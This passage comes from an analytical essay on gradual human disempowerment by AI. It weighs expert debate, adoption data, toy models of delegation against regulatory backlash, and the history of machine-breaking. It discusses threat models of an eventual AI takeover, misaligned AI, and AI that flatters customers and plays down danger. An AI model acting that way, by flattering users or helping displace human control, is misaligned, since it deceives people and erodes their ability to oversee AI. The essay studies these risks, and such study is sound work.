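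Kulveit argued against relying on capital income because shares are worth only as much as the state's willingness to protect property. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since wages depend on the state too. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. He added that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter pointed out that the legal restrictions on investing would exclude AI systems at least as strictly as people, so the likely winners would be the few humans with access.

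Davidson proposes a way to reduce people's dependence on the state. A government could use taxes on AI to give everyone a lump sum, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5% return, $400,000 would provide $20,000 a year without a new vote in parliament each year, though a later government could still change the law and take the money back.

### Whether good institutions protect one another

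Kulveit and colleagues warn that trouble in the economy, the state or culture would spread to the other two. Davidson asks why the same links wouldn't spread good health. All three serve people reasonably well today, so people with money could support media they like, and voters could protect people's money. He also describes a balancing loop within culture. People whom AI content exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were doing well:

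exploitative content → (+) users visibly doing badly → (−) imitation → (+) exploitative content

Krueger agreed that culture and the economy are tightly linked but thought they could just as easily go wrong together. He has a point, because a good starting position helps only if there is no strong pressure against it, and replacing human labour would create very strong pressure. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could make people more willing to hand decisions to AI even if they kept their money.

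Kulveit also doubted that consumers could steer culture, because culture shapes what consumers want. He thinks anonymous accounts influence Elon Musk's views, for example, even though the people in India and Pakistan who run them have almost no money. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing culture. Duvenaud didn't find this reassuring, since humans already produce clickbait for profit.

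One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI makes content very cheap, groups defending human interests might need only 1% of the total budget to make material about as engaging as their opponents'. That would remove the advantage of having more money, but it's a guess about a market that doesn't exist yet.

### Who would be left to respond

Davidson expects a few countries and AI companies to dominate, with perhaps dozens of people controlling them. These people would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all end up powerless.

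Kulveit thinks this overestimates the people at the top, who often serve an institution more than they control it. The British government acts in the King's name, for example, but the King has little say. A commenter objected that the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II.

Krueger replied that leaders might see the danger and still choose it. Someone might accept an eventual AI takeover in exchange for a century of wealth and power, and rivals would feel pressure to make the same bargain. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to share the gains. Another reply to the point about truthful advisers was that political leaders often listen to bad ones now. Davidson thought AI advisers were less likely to give enough warning of a disappointing future than of one in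 which everybody died.

Much of the disagreement is about how well AI will do what people want, which researchers call alignment. Davidson thinks the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment require AI that is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. He doubts that AI would stay this way, because millions of AI systems could work on fixing the misalignment. He thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Krueger feared that well-aligned systems would perform worse than the alternatives, and that competition would therefore keep people from using them.

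Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

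Davidson's most important concession is that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they didn't need, and that power could pass to a few owners, executives and officials without any of them plotting to seize it. He calls this concentration of power because some humans would stay in charge, but it would still disempower most people. The small group that could most easily coordinate would also have gained from the change, so it might have little interest in giving others their influence back.

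### How quickly AI spreads

Flight accuses CitriniResearch of confusing how fast AI improves with how fast companies adopt it. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the remaining users have less to gain. A simple version is:

growth in delegation = r × D × (1 − D/K)

Here D is the share of work that AI does, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Growth stops when D reaches K. The ceiling is hard to estimate from early figures. If AI does 5% of the work and r is 50% a year, delegation grows by 2.1 percentage points in the next year with a ceiling of 30%, and by 2.4 with a ceiling of 95%. An S-curve can also have a high ceiling, as it did with electricity, which reached nearly every factory.

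Flight also argues that the cost of computing power would limit the replacement of workers:

delegation → (+) demand for computing → (+) price of computing → (−) delegation

Companies have no reason to automate a task once the computing costs more than paying a person to do it. But Flight doesn't estimate how much work AI would do before reaching that limit, and cheaper chips would raise the limit.

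In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI could be as transformative as electricity, but that adoption might also take decades. Electric power had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Organisations using AI also have to change how they work, and much of what their staff know isn't written down. Where mistakes could have serious consequences, developers have to test in the real world, which is partly why self-driving cars took more than two decades.

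The adoption figures for 2026 mostly fit this account. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that the share of US workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026 (figures cited in Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*), then fell to 40.5% in August. The share of all working hours it accounted for also fell, from 6.3% in May to 5.3% in August. One survey round may be a blip, but these figures don't show runaway growth. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", because fewer than half of workers use generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks where it has spread.

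Other evidence suggests faster change. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that a PC cost much more to try. The survey also relies on workers to report their own use, so it could miss the kind of delegation that matters most for disempowerment. If a company closes a call centre and has AI answer the phones, the former staff no longer count as workers and nobody reports using the AI.

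Capability is improving much faster than adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with small changes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that automates AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an early test of that possibility, in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to tackle the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

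Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan to repeat such tests and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their case for slow change therefore depends more on people and organisations adapting slowly than on AI being weak.

### Mistakes as a reason to keep people in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor supply a balancing loop that the published maps lack. They predict that companies will keep control of AI mainly for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth using:

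delegation → (+) costly mistakes → (+) human control → (−) delegation

The two researchers' main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety. They believe the companies' approaches to safety helped cause these results, though examples from a few companies in one industry can't prove it.

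They also give social media algorithms as a counterexample. People blame these algorithms for many problems, but it is hard to show that one caused a particular harm, so companies have paid little for it and regulators have been slow to act. Disempowerment looks more like this than like a car crash, because there may be no single accident or obvious culprit. The loop would also weaken as AI became more reliable, because a company whose AI rarely makes costly mistakes has little commercial reason to keep people in charge of it.

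In their later work, Kapoor and Narayanan don't treat correction as automatic. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they favour making society more resilient to AI-related harm, but call US policy on this "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures. They also warn that criminals can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. In his talk, Narayanan said that AI systems owning and running companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. He thinks people can prevent this, but only through hard political work.

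These researchers would like to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, want to know whether drug testing could be faster, so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. That could save lives, but similar reforms elsewhere would speed up delegation to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI's effects on society will threaten human survival, but they count concentration of power and democratic backsliding among its serious risks. Slow adoption gives people more time to prevent these outcomes but doesn't ensure that they will.

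### Where the two views part

Davidson, Flight, and Narayanan and Kapoor have different reasons for expecting correction. Whether they or Kulveit and colleagues are closer to the truth depends on several things that evidence can help to settle:

- **Speed:** whether people can respond before delegation becomes too hard to reverse
- **History:** whether resistance to earlier machines changed the outcome or only delayed it
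- **Politics:** whether anger and visible harm lead to binding limits on AI, or only to promises and payments
- **Liability:** whether lawsuits and insurance costs make companies keep people in charge
- **Failures:** whether companies bring workers back when AI fails, or wait for a better model
- **Customers:** whether buyers will pay extra for human work when AI's is just as good
- **Wages:** whether lower pay would keep people competitive, and at what standard of living
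- **Physical limits:** whether shortages of energy, computing power and capital would stop delegation or only slow it
- **Leverage:** whether any of these forces would still protect people once institutions didn't need them

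## The case that the outcome depends on speed, with a worked model

Kulveit and colleagues could be right that counter-forces weaken as people lose leverage, and Davidson could also be right that people will notice and respond. The outcome would then depend on which happens first. A response that might succeed while institutions still need people might fail ten years later. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, argues more generally that the timing of a rule matters as much as its content, because once a few companies dominate a market or an institution settles into a routine, the change can be hard or impossible to reverse.

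In this view, "fast enough" means little without numbers. A simulation can't supply the real-world numbers, but it can show which processes must be faster than which others.

### A simulation of harm, anger and regulation

AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on AI safety projects. In early 2026, one team built a simulation, mainly for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies, to look for paths towards an international treaty pausing AI development. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a June post by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes the result.

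The simulation has three layers. The bottom layer, "Reality", contains the technical and commercial forces that drive AI development. These feed "Perception", which covers the harm AI does now and may do later. Perception feeds "Response", where activists, a worried public and the AI industry compete to shape national and international rules. Those rules restrain AI capability in the bottom layer, which completes a balancing loop nearly the same as the backlash loop for delegation.

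The team sets this loop against a reinforcing one, in which better AI provides better research tools and attracts more investment, both of which improve AI further. The industry can also weaken the backlash by paying for lobbying, making voluntary promises so that binding rules seem unnecessary, or narrowing the meaning of "safety" to minor problems.

Every variable in the simulation runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and the team warns that many of the simulation's assumptions break down at that level. The scale keeps the arithmetic simple, but it's hard to say what a public grievance of 0.4 would look like. The simulation also replaces individual disasters with a steady "incident rate", although public anger often follows a single unpredictable event.

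When a run produced an implausible result, the team took it as a sign that the logic behind it needed rechecking. That is a sensible way to find flaws in your reasoning, but it means the results aren't independent evidence about what will happen. The team also ran out of time for a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings over a reasonable range to see which results hold. Without one, nobody can tell whether a result comes from the structure of the loops or from the numbers chosen. WillPetillo and colleagues regard the diagram as the main product and use the output mostly to check that the diagram makes sense.

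### Losses multiply and delays add

The team's main finding is that an advance in AI leads to a rule only after many steps, and that each step takes time and weakens the pressure for a rule. People have to hear about a harm, care about it and press politicians, who then have to act.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the strength of a loop as the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose the path from harm to regulation has five steps, and each passes on 70% of the pressure it receives. About 17% of the original pressure reaches the end (0.7⁵). If one step passed on all the pressure it received, this would rise to about 24%. The delays add up, so five steps of six months each take two and a half years.

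For this reason, the team values anything that skips a step or speeds one up. A transparency law such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act could help a government respond much sooner to a later incident, even though the law may look too mild to matter.

The team thinks it is even more important to find steps that amplify the pressure. The public might react to an incident more strongly than the damage alone would justify, perhaps because it suggests that worse is coming. Politicians might also do more than voters demand. If one of the five steps passed on 150% of the pressure instead of 70%, the total would rise from 17% to 36%. Because the steps multiply, though, lobbyists can halve the whole response by halving any one of them.

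### A race between growth and limits

The team also built a much smaller model, in which a limiter restrains a growing capacity. Capacity levels off only if the gap between the two turns into new limits faster than capacity accelerates. If the gap turns into limits more slowly, capacity grows exponentially, and if the rates are equal, it grows linearly. The starting capacity and the overall pace affect how soon capacity levels off and at what height, but not whether it does.

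A few equations reproduce this behaviour. They are an illustration, not the team's own formulas. Let C be the capacity, which here stands for the amount of delegation to AI, and let L be the limits that people have built up through rules and refusals. The gap G = C − L is the part of delegation that nothing yet restrains. Then:

dC/dt = a × G

dL/dt = k × G

The left-hand sides mean the speed at which C and L change, in units per year. Unrestrained delegation leads to more delegation at a rate a, and because people notice it and object, it also leads to more limits at a rate k. So a is the gain of the reinforcing loop and k is the gain of the balancing loop. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

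dG/dt = (a − k) × G

If k is larger than a, the gap shrinks towards zero and delegation stops growing. If k is smaller, the gap widens forever.

Suppose delegation starts at 1 with no limits in place, and a = 0.5, so that delegation would grow by about 65% a year if nothing restrained it. Delegation then levels off at 3 if k = 0.75 and at 2 if k = 1. In general it stops at k/(k − a), so it grows a lot first if the balancing loop is only slightly stronger than growth. With k = 0.55, for example, delegation grows elevenfold before it stops, which may be too late to do people much good.

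Starting the response late also raises the final level. If k = 0.75 but nobody responds for the first two years, delegation has reached 2.7 when the response begins, and it levels off at about 8.2 instead of 3. It still levels off because the limits are as effective as they would have been at the start.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold in AI research. He compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder the next improvement becomes. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Money and staff can produce rapid progress even when the ratio is below 1, so rapid progress doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed. Fast growth in delegation today likewise wouldn't show that the balancing loop is too weak to level it off, because in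 the example where delegation levels off at 3, it grows fastest at the very beginning.

Burtsev's model also suggests that treating a as constant is too simple. Research gets harder as it advances, and each new AI system takes time to build. Delegation may slow for similar reasons once AI has taken over the easy tasks. The equations above leave this out, so they probably understate how well the brakes would work.

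### A brake that growth wears down

So far k has been constant, however much work people delegate. Kulveit and colleagues would object that this assumes away the problem, because they think people's ability to impose limits depends on leverage that delegation destroys.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book based on a computer model of the world's population and economy, dealt with a similar difficulty. Sawin (2004) lists the model's four main assumptions: growth is exponential, the planet has physical limits, people learn of the limits late and respond late, and overuse can erode the limits. For example, catching too many fish this year leaves fewer to breed for the next. In the model, these assumptions were enough to make growth overshoot the limits without anyone intending it.

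Replacing k with k × (1 − C/10) adds erosion to the delegation example. The brake then weakens as delegation grows and fails completely once delegation reaches ten times its starting level. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.75, delegation levels off at 3 without erosion but keeps growing with it. When delegation reaches 3.33, the brake has weakened to 0.5, the same strength as growth, and a gap of about 0.59 remains. The gap then widens again, and delegation passes 10 after about 18 years.

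This would be hard to see coming. After two years, delegation is at 1.79 without erosion and 1.86 with it. Its growth is slowing in both cases, and with erosion it keeps slowing for more than six years before picking up again. Someone who saw only the first few years might reasonably conclude that the backlash was working.

A stronger brake can stop delegation despite some erosion. With k = 1, delegation stops at about 2.55, compared with 2 without erosion. For delegation to stop, k/a must exceed about 1.77, whereas without erosion it only has to exceed 1.

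Erosion also makes a late start much more dangerous. Suppose that k = 1 and nobody responds until delegation has grown from 1 to 1.35, which takes a little over seven months. The brake that would have stopped delegation at 2.55 if applied at once now fails to stop it at all. In the model, whether an equally determined public succeeds can depend on when it starts, so the speed view can be correct even though the other two views disagree about whether resistance works. The seven months come from invented values and are not an estimate of how long people really have.

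The result depends on how the brake weakens. If it weakened for a while but never fell below some fixed strength greater than 0.5, delegation would always level off eventually. Counter-forces that don't rely on people being useful, such as a company's wish to avoid expensive mistakes, might provide such a minimum.

The brake could even get stronger as delegation grows. Davidson expects better AI to help people understand what is happening and respond to it. We can represent this by replacing k with k × (1 + C/10) and starting with a k of only 0.4. Delegation then levels off at about 7.7, even though the brake is weaker than growth at first. If the brake stayed weaker, delegation would grow without limit. In this model, Kulveit and Davidson disagree largely about whether delegation lowers or raises k, which the model can't settle without evidence on human leverage.

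### A brake that responds late

A late start is a single delay, after which people respond to the situation in front of them. Legislators and regulators may instead lag behind permanently, so that this year's rules always respond to the problem as it was some time ago. If the lag is τ years and k is constant, the equation for the gap becomes:

dG/dt = a × G(now) − k × G(τ years ago)

A lag like this can make the system swing back and forth. Limits keep arriving after the gap has closed, because they were prompted by the earlier, wider gap. They reduce delegation more than the current problem requires. People relax the limits in response, but by then delegation may be rising again.

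The swings die away if the lag is short and grow if it is long. The boundary between the two is:

critical delay = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

Here arccos is the inverse cosine, in radians. The formula applies when k is larger than a, since otherwise the brake fails even without a lag. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, use the formula for this kind of equation. Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives a more general treatment.

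With a = 0.5 and k = 1, the critical delay is about 1.2 years. With a one-year delay, delegation climbs to about 2.6, falls back, and settles at 2 after some more swings. With a delay of a year and a half, each swing is larger than the last. With delays of more than about 5.4 years, delegation keeps growing without swings because the limits never catch up, even though the brake is nominally twice as strong as growth.

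A stronger response makes the critical delay shorter, because acting more forcefully on old information overcorrects more. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that once the lag reaches 1/a, which is two years in this example, no value of k works. The table gives the critical delay in years for several growth rates and strengths of response.

| Strength of response (k/a) | a = 0.1 (11% a year) | a = 0.25 (28% a year) | a = 0.5 (65% a year) | a = 1 (172% a year) |
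|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The faster delegation grows, the sooner a response has to arrive. If unrestrained delegation would grow by 11% a year, a legislature that lags by five years can bring it under control with a response twice as strong as growth. At 172% a year, the same response has to arrive within about seven months. This is a good reason why the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matters.

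Ever-growing swings are unrealistic, since delegation can't fall below zero. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies a more complicated equation in which a regulator punishes misbehaviour using old information. There too, delay alone makes a stable system swing, and a sharper response again means a shorter delay is enough to start the swings, but they stay within bounds.

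Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network, some of which took advantage of every quiet period in enforcement. With these agents, the system was perfectly stable when the regulator responded at once, but 96% of runs ended in large swings once the delay reached eight steps. Agents that never changed their behaviour did not cause these swings. If this applies to AI, a slow regulator would have the most trouble with companies that automate whenever enforcement slackens. Itkin calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and cites earlier work on a class of models that stay stable however long the delay is.

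Some brakes act without this lag. Richardson's *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* uses the example of an epidemic that slows down as it runs out of people to infect. System dynamicists call this pattern "limits to growth" because growth uses up something it depends on. Each infection immediately removes one susceptible person, so the brake keeps pace with the spread. A shortage of electricity for data centres might work similarly, but a law against some use of AI would lag.

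People could also make up for a lag by planning ahead. Kunisch and Rodrigues mainly study a controller that acts on a prediction of where a process will be when the action takes effect. In politics, this would mean passing rules this year for the amount of delegation expected in two years. The forecast would have to be fairly good, and politicians would have to act on it before most voters had felt any harm. Public anger can't easily push them to do this, because it usually follows harm.

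### The missing numbers

Two loops can make delegation stop at 2 or at 11, swing back and forth, or grow without limit. The diagram is the same in every case except erosion, which needs an extra arrow. We therefore learn little about the outcome from adding a balancing loop to a map of disempowerment until someone estimates how strong the loop is, how late it acts and how much it weakens over time.

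Schaffernicht, in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, concludes that only experienced modellers should use causal loop diagrams, partly because nobody can run them as simulations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which maps how countries compete over AI, illustrates the problem. Its diagrams include limits on skilled workers, water and electricity, and its charts show growth levelling off as a country reaches them. But the researchers "presume" this S-shaped growth rather than calculating it, so the charts can't show whether the limits would act in time.

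The real values of a and k are unknown. The growth rate would be negative for part of 2026 if estimated from the Harvard figures on working hours. Estimating k would be even harder, because it requires knowing how much delegation a given amount of public anger prevents.

Rough ranges would still be useful. If a is closer to 0.1 than to 1, ordinary legislation may be quick enough, but if it's closer to 1, even an emergency law could come too late. Data on how long legislatures take to respond to visible harm would help estimate the delay. Evidence from people whom employers or governments no longer need would help show how quickly the brake weakens.

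## What past resistance to automation achieved

Workers resisted automation long before AI, and some of them slowed its spread. Much of the best evidence comes from England, where crowds broke machines in repeated waves from the late 17th century to the 1830s. The English cases in the table below come from Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, and the last two rows are modern American cases.

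| Case | Cause | Action | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jennies, Lancashire, 1768–69 | Threat to hand spinners' work | Burning machines | Brief delay, because the growing cotton industry hired displaced workers |
| Spinning jennies, Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | Threat to hand spinners' work | Riots | No widespread use until the late 1780s |
| Cloth-finishing machines, Wiltshire, 1802 | Threat to a skilled trade | Strikes, threats and arson | Most mills waited several years |
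| Luddites, 1811–16 | Low pay, untrained labour and, in some areas, new machines | Breaking machines | Little lasting effect |
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Low pay and the loss of winter work | Breaking machines and arson | About ten years' delay in many districts |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Fear that studios would use AI to cut writers' pay and credit | Strike | Limits on AI in a contract that ran until May 2026 |
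| US dockworkers, 2024–25 | Fear of automated ports | Strike | Ban on full automation until 2030 |

### The Luddites and the army

The Luddites were textile workers who named themselves after Ned Lud, who is said to have destroyed knitting machines in Leicester in 1779. The stocking frames they first attacked had been in use for about two centuries. Knitters around Nottingham objected that employers were using the frames to make cheap, low-quality goods with untrained, lower-paid workers.

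In early 1811, some knitters removed small parts from the frames and left them in local churches, promising to return them if employers offered fair terms. When this failed, a crowd broke about 60 frames in one night. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot". The attack worked for a while. Two weeks later, a public meeting agreed to restore the old rates of pay. But some employers ignored this and later agreements, and the attacks resumed.

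In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machines themselves. Shearing frames did the work of these skilled men, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. In spring 1812, within a fortnight of the attacks reaching Leeds, croppers had destroyed most of the frames kept outside the largest mills or frightened the owners into disabling them. They then attacked the big mills, with less success. Soldiers and armed men defended William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Croppers later murdered a different mill owner.

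The government sent troops, and Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. In Nottingham, officials and employers set up a £2,000 reward fund for information. Attacks continued for some time, but Griffin concludes that repression and the strength of the factory system effectively ended organised machine-breaking in the clothing trades. Isolated attacks occurred until 1816.

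The Yorkshire campaign was most effective against small workshops, which couldn't defend themselves. Large mills could get soldiers to protect them, so the violence may have helped the most mechanised firms by disabling their smaller competitors' machines.

### Why rulers stopped blocking machines

British governments hadn't always sided with the owners of machines. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in his book *The Technology Trap* that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked or banned labour-saving technology (Aviva Investors, *The technology trap*, 2019). Powerful guilds opposed inventions that threatened their members' work, and rulers feared that unemployed workers would revolt. FEPS's review of the book gives the example of Francis I of Austria, who blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology as late as the early 19th century (*Automation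 a boon or bane for workers*).

In system dynamics terms, fear of unrest completed a balancing loop:

labour-saving machines → (+) fear of unrest → (+) bans → (−) labour-saving machines

Frey thinks competition between states weakened this loop. According to Tech Human's summary of his book *The Technology Trap*, the British government considered mechanised factories critical to Britain's position in trade, so it used troops against the workers and allowed the machines to spread. Repression mostly kept order without losing the foreign business that a ban would have lost.

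Kulveit and colleagues similarly predict that rivalry between countries will push governments towards AI. But British workers in 1812 also had very little political power, which Frey treats as part of the explanation. At most 3% of the English population could vote. A democratic government today would find it harder to send the army against a large group of displaced workers, at least while votes still decide who governs.

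### What the Swing rioters won

Farm labourers were probably the most successful English machine-breakers. In August 1830, men in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Labourers had threshed by hand, which provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. The protests spread across 45 counties, and farmers and clergymen received threatening letters signed by a fictional "Captain Swing".

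In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had contributed to the unrest. They searched newspapers and farming surveys for mentions of the machines in 9,674 parishes and compared their locations with records of the riots. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

This comparison could mislead, for instance if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. So the researchers compared parishes by soil type, which farmers' fears couldn't affect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they hadn't had more unrest before the machines spread.

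The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the simple comparison, with other differences between parishes held constant, each extra machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots. That is probably too low, because the newspapers missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertisements mentioning one. The soil method gives more than six extra riots per machine, which is hard to accept as a typical effect when the average parish had 0.3 riots.

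The link between threshing machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers who could find work in a town left instead of rioting, although they consider this result tentative. If they are right, automation causes more unrest when workers have fewer other jobs to turn to. AI that could do most jobs would leave fewer alternatives than the threshing machine did.

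A court gave the first machine-breakers in Kent only four days in jail, which other labourers took as a sign that the protests were justified. Later courts were much harsher, sending 644 people to prison, transporting 505 to what is now Tasmania and having 19 executed. Many farmers had raised pay to calm the protesters, but some cut wages again within weeks.

Griffin finds that in many districts threshing machines didn't return to general use until the start of the 1840s, and considers this perhaps the rioters' greatest success. Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that many farmers put their machines aside to placate labourers, or because their landlords told them to. Some employers were still cautious in the 1860s. For example, they might thresh their wheat by machine but keep the flail for barley, to avoid displacing too many people at once.

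These rioters did better than the Luddites partly because farmers feared arson and couldn't guard every haystack. Threshing machines also saved farmers less than mill machinery saved manufacturers, at least where labour was cheap. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued in 1831 that the machines were hardly profitable. Farmers also faced less foreign competition, because the Corn Laws restricted grain imports until 1846. This would fit Frey's theory, since landowners could give in to their labourers without losing the market to France.

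Farmers also had to help pay for the people they displaced. Each parish supported its own poor through a local tax, which made unemployment expensive for local employers:

machine threshing → (+) unemployed labourers → (+) parish taxes → (−) machine threshing

Collins describes a Northamptonshire farmer who normally used the flail because his parish had too little work, and parishes that paid farmers to keep using it. This loop is especially relevant to AI because it relies on a law that makes employers pay for displacing workers, so it can work even when employers don't need them. But governments can repeal such laws, and a company that serves the whole world would notice the cost of local unemployment much less than a farmer did.

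Collins links the faster spread of threshing machines after 1835 to farms' growing demand for labour, and from 1850 to people leaving the countryside. Adoption therefore sped up largely because labourers had become scarcer. By the 1880s, a century after the first practical models, machines threshed nearly all the grain in Britain. The riots didn't stop the technology, but they achieved a real benefit by delaying it until it did less damage to the people it replaced.

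### Whether the riots widened the vote

The Swing riots may also have helped change who could vote. In March 1831, a bill to reform Parliament passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. The Whig government called an election, in effect a referendum on the bill, and won a solid majority. The Great Reform Act became law in June 1832.

Aidt and Franck (2015) argue in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* that the riots frightened voters into supporting reform. Most of the unrest fell between the elections of 1830 and 1831, so they could compare how results changed in places with many riots nearby and those with few. Each extra riot within 10 kilometres of a constituency was associated with a rise of about 0.47 percentage points in the share of its seats won by reformers. The riots had no such association with the 1830 results, which came before most of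 them.

Across England, the reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the increase, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole increase. One of these methods predicts each constituency's number of riots from its travelling time to Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots.

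Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes their conclusion. He argues that the larger estimates come from a method that ignores differences in how constituencies responded. In his view, the historical evidence doesn't show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. The Whig leaders had also favoured limited reform long before 1830. Riots in the industrial towns in May 1832 helped get the bill past the House of Lords.

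Even if Aidt and Franck are right, the rioters didn't gain the vote. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6% by including more property owners, but it still excluded farm labourers. Two years later, the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law that restricted relief outside the workhouse. Anger about machines may therefore have moved power from one well-off group to a slightly larger one. A future government facing unrest over AI could similarly make concessions to whichever groups it still needed.

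### Robots and the 2016 election

Modern voters can express their anger about automation through elections. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, examined whether industrial robots influenced the 2016 US presidential election. They compared local labour markets with different exposure to robots and tested this explanation against others, including trade and offshoring. Donald Trump received significantly more support in places more exposed to robots.

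The researchers then estimated what would have happened if exposure to robots hadn't increased in the years just before the election. In this scenario, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin vote for Hillary Clinton, and she becomes president. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so even a small shift in votes, whether from robots or many other causes, could have changed the result.

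Trump campaigned against imports and immigration rather than robots. If the study is right, some of the anger that automation caused went towards a programme that did nothing to limit it:

automation → (+) job losses → (+) votes for radical change → (+) tariffs and limits on migration

No arrow leads back to automation, so this isn't a balancing loop. Tariffs and migration limits might even encourage automation, since a company that moves production to a country with high wages and fewer migrant workers has more reason to buy robots.

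This wasn't because voters supported automation. In an earlier version of the study, Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 85% of Americans favoured restricting machines to hazardous jobs. But voters can't easily act on that view when neither main candidate offers such a policy. Workers can also see that a factory has moved to Mexico more easily than that a robot has made a future job unnecessary. Local opposition to AI data centres in 2025 and 2026 has had a more visible target.

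The English machine-breakers had mixed targets too. Swing rioters demanded higher wages and lower church taxes, and in some places pulled down workhouses. Irish immigration had put further pressure on their incomes. The rioters attacked machines partly as the nearest symbol of their poverty. Many of the machines had been in place for years. So it may take a recession or a bad harvest to turn long-standing automation into a political crisis, and the resulting demands may have little to do with technology.

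### Limits written into contracts

Unions can target a technology more precisely than voters can. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the contract that followed, studios couldn't require writers to use AI and had to tell them if any material they received was AI-generated. Studios also couldn't use AI output to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The contract didn't ban AI from the industry, and writers could still use it if the studio agreed.

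Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract prohibits fully automated equipment but allows other new technology if employers protect jobs. It runs until the end of September 2030.

The two groups had different kinds of leverage. Dockworkers can stop a large share of the country's trade within hours. They can use this power to protect their jobs, and a ban on full automation preserves the jobs that give them the power, which creates a reinforcing loop in their favour. The loop depends on automated ports not taking over the business. Dockworkers can prevent this more easily than most people because cargo for New York can't simply go through an automated port like Rotterdam.

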